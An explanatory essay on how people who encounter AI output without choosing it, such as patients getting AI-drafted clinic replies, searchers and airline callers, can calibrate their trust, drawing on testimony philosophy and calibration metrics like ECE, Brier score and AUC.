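# Calibrating trust in AI among people who did not choose to use it

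## Who are the bystanders, and what is well-calibrated trust?

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a source and how often the source deserves it. Engineers and psychologists used the idea to explain why pilots sometimes keep relying on a failing autopilot and factory workers sometimes refuse to use an automatic controller that works. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), including large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of this research concerns people who operate the system themselves, but many others encounter AI because somebody else decided to use it.

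A patient, for instance, writes to a clinic to ask when to take a test. Software drafts an answer, and a doctor edits a few lines and sends it under their own name. Someone else searches online for information about a drug and finds an AI-written paragraph above the links (Google calls its version the AI Overview). A traveller phones an airline about a cancelled flight and gets an AI agent, a program that talks with the caller and can look up or change the booking.

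Each of these people is a bystander, meaning a person who encounters an AI system's output or service without having chosen to use the system. The patient is also a recipient, meaning a bystander to whom another person or an organisation sends AI-drafted text. The nearest term in the research literature is "non-user". In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of AI assistants that came to involve people besides their main user. They use the term for anyone who does not operate the assistant directly but is affected by it through information about them, microphones and cameras, or the assistant's outputs. The airline's caller fits that definition badly, since they talk to the agent directly, but they are still a bystander because the airline chose to use the agent.

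### What a user has and a bystander lacks

| | Chatbot user | Patient | Searcher | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picked the system | Picked the clinic, at most | Picked the search engine but not the summary | Picked the airline but not the agent |
| Prompt | Wrote it | Wrote a question to a doctor | Wrote a search query | Speaks freely, but the airline wrote the agent's instructions |
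| Feedback | Many answers, some soon put to the test | A few replies a year | Many summaries, few of them checked | One call, perhaps two |
| Settings and warnings | Sees both | Sees neither | Can scroll past | Can ask for a person or hang up |
| Knowledge that AI is involved | Certain | Only if the clinic mentions it | Usually, from a label | Depends on the greeting |

Bystanders differ in how much choice they have. The searcher chose the search engine and can easily switch to another. The caller bought the ticket months ago, probably without thinking about who would answer the phone. A patient in a town with one clinic has very little choice.

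People who write their own prompts know what they left out and can rephrase the question to compare answers, but the patient sees only the finished reply. If the software never received the patient's list of medicines, the reply may not show that. Chen and colleagues describe how developers build assistants on a "single-user assumption". The standard chat format has one slot for the human, and training tunes the model to respond to whoever fills it, which in the clinic is the doctor. Yet of the 123 additional parties that Chen and colleagues counted in their collection of risks, 41 received or took part in communication that an assistant carried for somebody else.

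Feedback is central to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account of appropriate trust in machines. An operator who relies on a machine watches it work and adjusts, while one who distrusts it stops using it and so stops learning about it. The output keeps reaching a bystander whether or not they trust it, but they seldom learn how it turned out. For example, a patient who takes a test on the advised date never learns whether an earlier date would have sufficed.

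People in this position fall back on reputation and hearsay, which can mislead. Lee and See cite an experiment on alarms. People normally respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false ones, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowdown, even though the alarm itself had not improved.

Bystanders cannot reliably tell for themselves whether AI wrote a text, either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test in which health professionals correctly identified 73% of the replies that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, had written to patients, but only 50% of those written by doctors.

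### The sender, the system and the message

A bystander can trust the person or organisation that sent a text, the AI system that drafted it, or the particular message. Trust in one need not carry over to the others. Lee and See point to workplace research in which trust in a supervisor and trust in the organisation rest on different grounds. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven "decision subjects", people about whom someone else had made a decision with AI's help. Without being prompted, one of these subjects, a job applicant, distinguished trust in the system from "trust in those who use the system".

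Trusting AI software is different from trusting the clinician who uses it, as a real exchange shows. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 16-week study of 100 clinicians, includes an answer to a patient who had had norovirus, a stomach bug, and planned to send in a stool sample. According to the software's draft, the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and the patient should wait until then. The clinician instead advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the test value came back high.

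If four weeks is the better advice, a patient is right to trust both this clinician and the message. But if the same clinician had been busier and sent the draft unedited, the patient would have trusted advice that was off by a week, even though the clinician's record would be just as good and the software's might be good too. Patients can also trust a message too little. A patient who hears that the clinic uses AI and has good reason to doubt the software may ignore the reply, and so miss advice that the clinician wrote.

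The patient has little information to tell these situations apart. Of the 919 replies in the study, clinicians started from the draft in 58%. In 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, they kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern across live pilots, where clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. So a patient who knows only that the clinic uses AI can rarely tell how much it contributed to a particular reply.

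The patient does see the doctor's signature. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, separate a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and propose that people use cues to judge the actual trustworthiness. A cue helps if it is relevant to the system's quality and available, and if the person notices it and gives it the right weight. One person's judgment of a system then becomes a cue for the next person. A doctor who signs a draft in effect vouches for it, and the patient may reasonably take the signature that way. How reliable a cue the signature is depends on whether the doctor read the draft before sending it.

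### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or a person. For bystanders, who often only want to know whether to believe something, trust can be defined more narrowly as the expectation that a source is accurate or well-meaning, held by someone who could be harmed if it is not. Somebody who idly reads an AI summary about a film star's age risks nothing, so they hardly need to trust it.

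Reliance is acting on a source's output, whether or not one trusts it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to reliance. In their example, an operator trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on.

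Bystanders are more likely to do the reverse and rely on a system without trusting it. A caller who thinks an airline's agent is useless still reads out a booking number to it because no human will pick up. The head of one AI company told Vereschak and colleagues that people may follow a recommendation because they "have no other solutions", and *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists employers' mandates and the difficulty of switching among the reasons people use a technology. So an airline that counts how many callers finish their business with the agent learns very little about whether they trust it.

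Lee and See name three grounds for trust in automation: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its makers built it for). They observe that people are often "thrust into" relationships with automation before they have seen it do anything, and that early trust may then depend on the stated purpose. An operator usually gets past this stage, but a bystander may never do so, because each clinic, company and website uses a different system with little visible history.

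Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities. They plot trust against capability, and the two match along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, which is trusting more than a source's record warrants. Points below it represent under-trust (their word is "distrust"), which is trusting less than the record warrants. Over-trust can lead people to misuse a machine, and under-trust can lead them to give up a good one.

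A person's trust can match a system's reliability on average even if they are bad at telling good output from bad. Suppose a clinic's replies are right eight times in ten. Anna puts 80% confidence in every reply. Ben puts 90% in the ones that are right and 40% in the ones that are wrong, which also averages 80%. Discernment is the difference between a person's trust in correct outputs and their trust in incorrect ones, so Ben's is 50 points and Anna's is zero. Lee and See describe a similar idea, "resolution", which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. They add "specificity", which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A searcher who accepts AI summaries about opening hours but checks the ones about drug doses shows some specificity.

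Suppose the clinic now announces that AI helps write its replies, and both patients lower their trust in every reply by 20 points. Anna's trust is now 60% for all replies, while Ben's is 70% for good replies and 20% for bad ones. Neither has become better at spotting a wrong reply, and both now trust the clinic less than its record warrants. This is a level shift, a change in average trust that leaves discernment unchanged. A level shift can also improve calibration. If Anna had started at 100%, the same announcement would have brought her average trust to the right level, though she would still trust bad replies as much as good ones.

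Studies that measure only how much people trust a system cannot distinguish these outcomes. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, excluded studies that only raised or lowered trust from their survey. They reasoned that one cannot tell whether a rise in trust was deserved without knowing how good the system is. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), much empirical work still measures trust as a single overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and something else.

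### When there is no dial to turn

Research on calibrating trust has developed around people who can control the automated system. Lee and See begin with accidents, including that of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system failed. Later experiments have also taken the user's point of view. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 papers and found 96 that properly tested a way of calibrating trust. Participants screened bags for dangerous objects, ran an orange-juice pasteurising plant or rode in automated vehicles. In the advice tasks, which appeared in every field from medicine to the military, participants could follow or reject the system's suggestion. All the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

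This approach is sensible because a laboratory can fix a machine's error rate and record every time the participant takes over, which lets researchers compare the machine's reliability with the participant's reliance on it. But the design assumes that the participant can take over.

Better-calibrated trust helps an operator decide when to leave a machine on and when to turn it off. A bystander doesn't have that control, so even perfectly calibrated trust can change nothing. For example, a caller may correctly judge that the agent has the refund rule wrong but have no other number to ring. The caller can still look up the rule, hold out for a human or take their business elsewhere, but these options are slower and more demanding. Under-trust also affects the two groups differently. An operator who wrongly rejects a machine can usually do the job by hand, whereas a patient who wrongly rejects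 a doctor's reply may have no other medical advice.

Several of the decision subjects in Vereschak and colleagues' interviews doubted that explanations of an AI recommendation would help them, since explanations are hard to follow and people rarely have time for them. They wanted room to negotiate, and some described themselves as mere "statistics" or as "filtered out". There were only seven of them, five of whom were job applicants, and most had technical backgrounds. They had also been subject to a decision, which is a harder position than that of the patient or the searcher, who can at least choose what to believe.

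*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that calibration presupposes a right answer to compare trust against and a decision whose options and aims stay fixed. Many real decisions have neither, and AI may itself change what a person wants while they are deciding. This is a serious problem for a patient deciding whether to have an operation, but much less of one for questions whose answers somebody can check, such as the date of a stool test or the terms of a refund.

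## Is it reasonable to believe a message without knowing whether AI wrote it?

A patient who reads a clinic's reply about a stool sample has to decide whether to believe it, usually without knowing who or what wrote it. Philosophers discuss such decisions as questions about testimony, a term they use for everything people learn from what others tell them, not only in court. Almost nobody doubts that people do learn this way. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018). Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing what one is told, and their answers lead to different conclusions when no person vouches for the text.

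### Evidence, default belief and a speaker's word

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately come from the hearer's own perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the view to Hume. The most ambitious form of reductionism requires evidence that people in general tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect such evidence. Anyone who checks Alice's word against Bill's must then check Bill's against somebody else's, and nobody has time to verify much history or medicine firsthand.

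Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), agrees that the general project is hopeless and requires only that a hearer have evidence about this speaker on this occasion. She splits trustworthiness into sincerity (the speaker believes what she asserts) and competence (if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true). The hearer must stay alert for signs that either is missing, though most people do this without noticing. The hearer can assume sincerity by default, but can assume competence only on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name or what she had for breakfast. On subjects that people often get wrong, which surely include how long a virus stays in the stool, the hearer needs to know something about this speaker's abilities.

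Anti-reductionists think even this is too strict. A three-year-old has no evidence that her parents are reliable, and a tourist who asks a stranger for directions has very little, yet both seem to learn something. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of whom to doubt. In Tyler Burge's modern version, a person is entitled to accept whatever is intelligible and "presented as true" unless there are stronger reasons not to, as Herbert (2025) explains in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*. Fricker calls this kind of licence "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Critics also give the examples of an anonymous blog post and of a notebook, apparently in English, that aliens drop on the pavement and that says tigers have eaten their friends. Someone who finds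 the notebook has no particular reason to doubt it, but would be rash to believe it.

Defenders of the assurance view think that both camps overlook what a speaker does when she tells someone something. Hinchman argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) that she invites the hearer to trust her and takes on part of the responsibility for his belief. Recognising that invitation gives him a reason to believe, without first having to weigh evidence about her. In Hinchman's example, a woman tells a man that it is noon. He slights her if he gives her word no weight at all, but if he merely overhears her telling someone else, he can ignore it without slighting anyone. The man she told can also demand her reasons later and complain if she has none. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) likewise distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement, on the grounds that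 the speaker takes responsibility for the statement's truth.

Jennifer Lackey replies with a case in which a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows the friend as well as you do, overhears. Only you received an assurance, yet Evelyn's belief seems just as well founded as yours. So an assurance may determine who can complain if the claim is false without making the belief any more likely to be true, which would be little help to a patient who mainly wants the right date.

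### Text that nobody asserted

Nobody at Google writes the AI summary above a searcher's results or reads it before it appears. On the assurance view, the searcher has therefore not been invited to trust the summary and can treat it only as evidence. The searcher is in a worse position than Evelyn, who at least overheard a person. Google might vouch for its system as a whole, but that is a weaker assurance than vouching for a particular summary. A thermometer's maker can likewise promise that the instrument generally works without promising that a particular reading is correct.

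Burge's principle gives more support to believing a message that AI may have written. Graham notes that Burge prefers the broad phrase "present-as-true" to "assertion", and a search summary certainly seems to be presented as true. But Burge bases the entitlement to believe on the idea that intelligible speech points to a rational source, and people dispute whether a language model is one. The natural honesty Reid describes belongs to human beings. One could answer that models learn from text by people who mostly meant to tell the truth. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) accepts this only in part. It says that a model "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", and that the inheritance supports belief only where correction towards the truth survived training. The paper also discusses Ruyant's proposal to treat chatbot output as props in a game of make-believe.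 But a sentence about a drug can be a good move in that game and still be false, so the searcher still has to find out whether it is true.

Fricker's approach requires the most work from the searcher. If the system has no beliefs, the searcher can assess only its competence, not its sincerity. Fricker prefers to assess a speaker by working out why this person would say this thing, which is hard to do with software. Her second choice is to use the speaker's track record, which a bystander seldom knows.

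Fricker did consider automated speech, if briefly. In remarks that Freiman and Miller (2020) quote in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, she gives the name "fake testimony" to automated train and telephone announcements that sound like a live person speaking. She allows that a traveller who discovers that a machine announced the departure time loses no reason to believe it, because the announcement still relays what is known. Freiman and Miller think such cases deserve a category of their own, "quasi-testimony". A machine's output qualifies if it meets two conditions:

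- its makers designed it to produce language that comes across much as human testimony would;
- the output conforms to a standard of accuracy borrowed from, or close to, the one for a human speaker in the same setting.

An airport announcement passes. An ECG trace fails, because it is not language.

Freiman and Miller keep the "quasi" because machines cannot joke or leave their script, have no moral worth, and make different kinds of mistakes from people. They warned that better machines might require them to reconsider, and chatbots now joke and change subject easily. The point about mistakes has held up better. Their example is a driver whose card was billed US$81 billion for a tank of petrol, a mistake no cashier would make. Readers' sense of how people make mistakes therefore doesn't help them much in judging software. The second condition is also harder for a language model to meet than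 for a loudspeaker reading out a timetable, because a model may summarise its sources accurately once and inaccurately the next time.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, later proposed a separate concept for chatbots, "AI-testimony". It has to state something, reach the reader with no other human directly involved, and come across like a person's words. The search summary fits, and so does much of what an airline's agent tells a caller. The doctor's reply does not, because the doctor is involved, so a patient who cannot tell who wrote the reply also cannot tell which concept applies.

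Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines do not testify. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing oneself to defending it. On their view, machines cannot make that commitment because they cannot bear responsibility, so their output gives no reason for belief until a person vouches for it. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. An observer who learns that the squawks are reliable can infer that something red is nearby, but the observer is then responsible for the inference. This is a large concession, because a reliable squawk is useful evidence to anyone who has watched the parrot long enough. Most bystanders have not, so they must depend on someone who has.

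*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points instead to how people treat chatbots' answers. Nobody rejects the date of the Battle of Hastings just because a chatbot supplied it. People look for corroboration and adjust their trust to the topic, as they do with human informants. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that people treat the answers as testimony, because they also check one thermometer against another.

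Whichever side is right, the searcher needs to know how often such summaries are correct and, ideally, when they are not. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) treats the second as a requirement. A source that is reliable on average may still fail to detect when it is unreliable, so a trustworthy source must also give the reader a detectable sign of its limits.

### Text that a person sends under their own name

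The doctor's signature matters on the assurance view because Hinchman's account depends on what the speaker intends and what the hearer recognises, and doesn't require the speaker to have composed the sentences. A doctor who reads a draft, agrees with it and sends it has told the patient something. A doctor who sends it unread has, as far as the patient can see, extended the same invitation to trust, but has not earned that trust, and the patient would be right to complain. Lackey's objection applies here too, since signing an unread draft does not make the advice correct.

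Freiman and Miller tell a story that fits this case well, though they use it to argue about instruments. Constable Azoulay, on patrol, wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Betty says she is fine, and the others pass her answer back to him. Everyone except Betty is responsible only for passing the message on accurately. A doctor who forwards an unread draft is in the paperboy's position, but the patient sees the doctor's signature and takes the doctor to be the source of the message.

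Another of Lackey's cases suggests that people can learn from a text even if the sender doesn't believe it or never thought about it. A creationist teacher teaches evolution from sound textbooks, and her pupils come to know things that she does not. By the same reasoning, a patient could learn from a draft that the doctor never read, provided the software is as dependable as a good textbook. Some philosophers reject the teacher case because they hold that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has.

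Sparrow and Flenady argue that vouching means something only if the person is suitably qualified and can tell whether the machine works properly. A doctor can check advice about norovirus, but a receptionist who sends the same draft probably cannot. It may be unjust to hold the receptionist responsible for a claim they could not check.

For Fricker, the patient's evidence about the doctor supports the message only to the extent that the doctor examined it. For Burge, the patient can reasonably believe the message by default unless they have a stronger reason to doubt it. Whether a notice that the clinic uses AI is such a reason depends on how the AI's drafts compare with what the doctor would have written unaided.

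### Can people trust AI, or only rely on it?

Many philosophers hold that the idea of trusting AI is confused. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites one version of this view: "People trust people, not technology." The standard argument is that genuine trust depends on the other party's goodwill or sense of obligation, and that AI, like a chair, has neither, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

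Freiman and Miller again take a middle position. Their "quasi-trust" is based on expectations about what a machine *ought* to do, whereas mere reliance is based on predicting what it will do from what it has done. Suppose the airline's phone system announces that a caller is third in line. The caller believes it because such announcements ought to be true, not because of any record of past queues. An engineer at a company that builds these systems told Freiman and Miller that the designers may just choose a number they think will keep people waiting. A caller who finds this out has good reason to feel deceived by the designers.

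Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about the concept of trust, they may be wrong about how people behave. People apply social rules to computers and perceive personalities in them. In one study the review cites, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This doesn't mean the software has goodwill, but it does complicate measurement, because people who rate their trust in an AI system may be judging its apparent honesty as well as its accuracy, and one can change without the other.

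Bystanders need not settle the dispute, since a patient can expect accuracy from the software and good intentions from the clinic that chose it.

### Do people check what they read?

People mostly believe what others tell them. In 1999, communication researcher Timothy Levine and colleagues described a "truth bias", which makes people more likely to judge a message true than deceptive, regardless of whether it is true. As a result, people identify truths more accurately than lies. Levine's later truth-default theory holds that people presume honesty, usually without considering the alternative, until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a clash with known facts. This habit serves them well because most messages are honest.

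Dan Sperber and colleagues, by contrast, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against misinformation and draw partly on the abilities people use to choose whom to cooperate with. In both accounts, people sometimes catch a lie, but the accounts differ on whether people check all the time in the background or only when something triggers it.

Experiments on lie detection partly support Levine. Bond and DePaulo, as quoted by Herbert, reviewed 384 research samples and found detection rates within a few points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) concludes, against Fricker, that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. But participants in a typical study watch short videos of strangers, so the results mainly show how well people detect lies from fidgeting, eye movements and tone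 of voice. As Herbert acknowledges, the studies hardly test whether people notice that a claim conflicts with something they know. Such conflicts are most of what a reader can check in a written message.

Herbert compares believing speakers to drawing marbles blindfolded from a jar with 90 red ones and 10 blue. Nine draws in ten will be red without any inspection, and if nearly all speakers are honest, believing them all is a reliable policy too. He attributes their honesty to social pressure, since liars feel shame, meet resentment and lose standing. That pressure acts on the doctor who signs a reply but not on the software, so only measurement can show what share of the software's messages are true. Honest people also make mistakes, so even for human authors the share of true messages will be lower than the share of honest ones. Believing every message also has a drawback that Herbert's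 standard of reliability leaves out, which is that the reader is as confident in the false messages as in the true ones, as Anna was with her clinic's replies.

Recipients rarely suspect that AI wrote a message unless something prompts them to. This is not surprising, because AI-drafted text is fluent, usually shows no sign of a motive to deceive, and often arrives under a familiar name.

### How far should suspicion of AI change belief?

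Suppose a reader does begin to suspect AI. Let *p* be the chance that AI wrote the message, *a* the share of such messages that AI gets right, and *h* the share that the human sender gets right. The expected reliability of the message is then

*R* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

This is an average of the two accuracies, weighted by how likely each author is. It can also be written as *R* = *h* + *p* × (*a* − *h*), so a stronger suspicion that AI wrote the message lowers reliability only if the AI is less accurate than the human. The two cases below use invented figures.

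| | Clinic's reply that depends on the patient's medicines, which the software never received | Letting agent's email about the rules on returning a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy (*a*) | 70% | 92% |
| Human's accuracy (*h*) | 90% | 70% |
| Reliability when *p* is 20% | 86% | 74% |
| Reliability when *p* is 70% | 76% | 85% |

The same increase in suspicion that AI wrote the message should lower belief in the clinic's reply by ten percentage points and raise belief in the agent's email by eleven. A tenant who trusts the email less because it sounds like a chatbot is adjusting their trust in the wrong direction.

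How far *p* should rise depends on the clue, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. A reader's own impression is a weak clue. The health professionals who tried to tell GPT-3.5's replies from doctors' recognised 73% of the AI's, but only half of the doctors'. If they took the other half for AI, then a reply that "sounds like AI" is about one and a half times as likely to come from AI as from a doctor, before considering how common each is. Starting from a *p* of 20%, that impression raises it to

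(0.20 × 0.73) / (0.20 × 0.73 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 27%

and lowers the reliability of the clinic's reply from 86% to just under 85%. To push *p* from 20% to 70%, a clue would have to be more than nine times as common in AI text as in human text. A notice from the clinic might manage that, but a suspiciously tidy paragraph would not.

The formula assumes a single author, but many clinic replies are AI drafts that a doctor has edited. Suppose doctors write half the replies alone and get 90% right, check and correct AI drafts for another 40% and get 94% right, and send the last 10% as unread AI drafts, of which 70% are right. Overall, just under 90% of replies are right, so learning that the clinic uses AI should barely change the patient's confidence in a reply. But if the patient finds an unfilled blank where their name should be, the estimate should fall towards 70%, because the blank suggests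 that AI wrote the draft and, more importantly, that nobody read it.

Bystanders rarely know *a* or *h* to within ten percentage points, but they may not need to. If a patient would act on advice that is at least 80% likely to be right, and both the doctor and the software exceed that on this kind of question, the patient can reasonably believe the reply without knowing which of them wrote it. Authorship matters when only one of them meets the patient's threshold. For a drug dose, the patient might want 99%, and perhaps neither reaches that, so it makes sense to ring the pharmacist whoever wrote the message.

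## How can miscalibrated trust be measured?

To tell whether readers trust AI text too much or too little, researchers need to compare how likely readers think each message is to be right with whether it is right. Few studies do this directly. In the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common method was to collect trust ratings for a reliable system and an unreliable one, and to treat trust as calibrated if the reliable system scored higher. This shows that people can rank the two systems, but not whether they still trust the worse one too much, because nobody can say whether four out of seven is the right rating for a system that is right 60% of the time.

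### Scoring trust against truth

Asking readers for probabilities avoids this problem. A researcher collects statements whose truth can be checked, shows them to readers and asks how likely each one is to be correct. Call a reader's answer for statement *i* their confidence, *c*ᵢ, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it is wrong. All the measures below are calculated from *c*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ.

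The average gap is the reader's mean confidence minus the share of statements that are correct:

*gap* = mean(*c*) − mean(*y*)

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative one means under-trust, but small gaps may not matter. The testbed in *CRiDiT* (2026) tracks trust while a person uses an AI system, and counts a gap as over-trust or under-trust only when it passes a threshold. The threshold should be lower for riskier uses.

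Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so researchers also draw a calibration curve. They group the statements by confidence, putting all those between 60% and 70% together, for example, and plot the share of each group that was correct. If a reader is perfectly calibrated, about 65% of the statements they rate at 65% are correct, and the points lie on a diagonal line. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from that line, weighted by the number of statements in each group:

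*ECE* = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*conf*ₘ − *acc*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of statements in group *m*, *N* is the total, *conf*ₘ is the group's average confidence and *acc*ₘ is the share of its statements that were correct. The ECE has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish over-trust from under-trust.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual answers:

*Brier* = mean of (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

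Zero is perfect, and a reader who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Discernment has to be measured separately. The simplest measure is the difference between a reader's mean confidence in correct statements and in wrong ones, as with Anna and Ben. Another is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gave a randomly chosen correct statement higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on how the reader ranks the statements by confidence, so it stays the same if the reader becomes more cautious about everything without changing that ranking.

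Suppose three people read the same 100 AI statements, of which 90 are correct.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each correct statement | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence in each wrong statement | 70% | 90% | 45% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Average gap | −20 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 | 50 points |
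| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Brier scores work out as follows:

- A: 0.9 × 0.30² + 0.1 × 0.70² = 0.13
- B: 0.9 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.90² = 0.09
- C: 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225

B is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the statements B rated at 90% are correct. But B gave the ten wrong statements the same rating as the others, so B can't tell which ones are wrong. C's average rating is also exactly right, but C's individual ratings are not calibrated, because all the statements C rated at 95% are correct and all those rated at 45% are wrong. C therefore has a worse ECE than B, even though C is the only one of the three who can tell correct statements from wrong ones.

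C has the best Brier score because the score reflects both qualities. It equals a term for the source's accuracy, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting statements into more and less accurate groups. The first term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three readers. A has a penalty of 0.20² = 0.04 and no credit. B has neither. C has a penalty of 0.0225 and a credit of 0.09, which cancels the first term. C's miscalibration is also easy to correct, by moving 95% up to 100% and 45% down to 0%. Telling A how accurate the source is could make A's ratings match B's, but no rescaling will help B find the errors, because B gave every statement the same number.

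The same thing happens with a model's own confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The model was right 53% of the time, but its average confidence was 97%. Rescaling its confidence brought the average down to 53% and cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16. The AUC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62.

### When readers only accept or reject

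Many experiments ask for a yes or a no instead of a probability. The hit rate, *H*, is then the share of correct statements that a reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong ones accepted. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses these terms to separate a person's ability to tell good advice from bad, *d′* ("d-prime"), from a general readiness to accept advice, the criterion *k*:

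*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*k* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative *k* means the reader accepts most things. A pure level shift changes *k* but not *d′*.

If a reader accepts everything or nothing, *z* becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total, and advises estimating *d′* across several tests. Using several tests matters when errors are rare. If B accepts all 100 statements, the corrected rates are 90.5/91 and 10.5/11, and *d′* is about 0.85 even though B has shown no discernment.

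Researchers often make half of the AI's answers wrong so that discernment is easier to measure. But a person who reasonably expects software to be right most of the time will then look gullible.

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight hard exam questions with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong, and paid 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw a reasoning trace (the text a model generates before its answer) or arguments for and against the answer. The trace raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 76%. The paper concludes that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

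Its figures don't quite support this. People who saw a trace and people who saw both sides judged the same share of answers correctly, 60.4%, against 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so equal accuracy means that both groups accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by the same margin, about 21 points. The two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. Those who saw a trace accepted about 55% of the wrong answers, and those who saw both sides accepted about 47%. This is still a good reason to prefer two-sided arguments when a false belief would be harmful, but each group had only 25 people, so the estimates are rough.

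### What readers think a language model knows

The best-known study of this kind, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), compares readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence in them. The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers extracted the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer and did not show it to participants.

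Steyvers and colleagues compare how well readers' confidence and the models' own confidence match the truth, and call the difference the calibration gap. Readers' expected calibration error (ECE) was much higher than the models'. Readers of GPT-3.5's answers had an ECE of about 0.29, so their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average. On the multiple-choice questions, most of this error was over-trust. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

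The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. The models' confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia, while the readers' was only 0.59 to 0.60. So the models' internal confidence contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. Internal confidence is still an imperfect guide. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), AUCs for various confidence signals cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

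A second set of experiments varied the wording and length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. Readers were less confident when an explanation opened with "I am not sure". Longer explanations raised their confidence overall but did not help them spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was.

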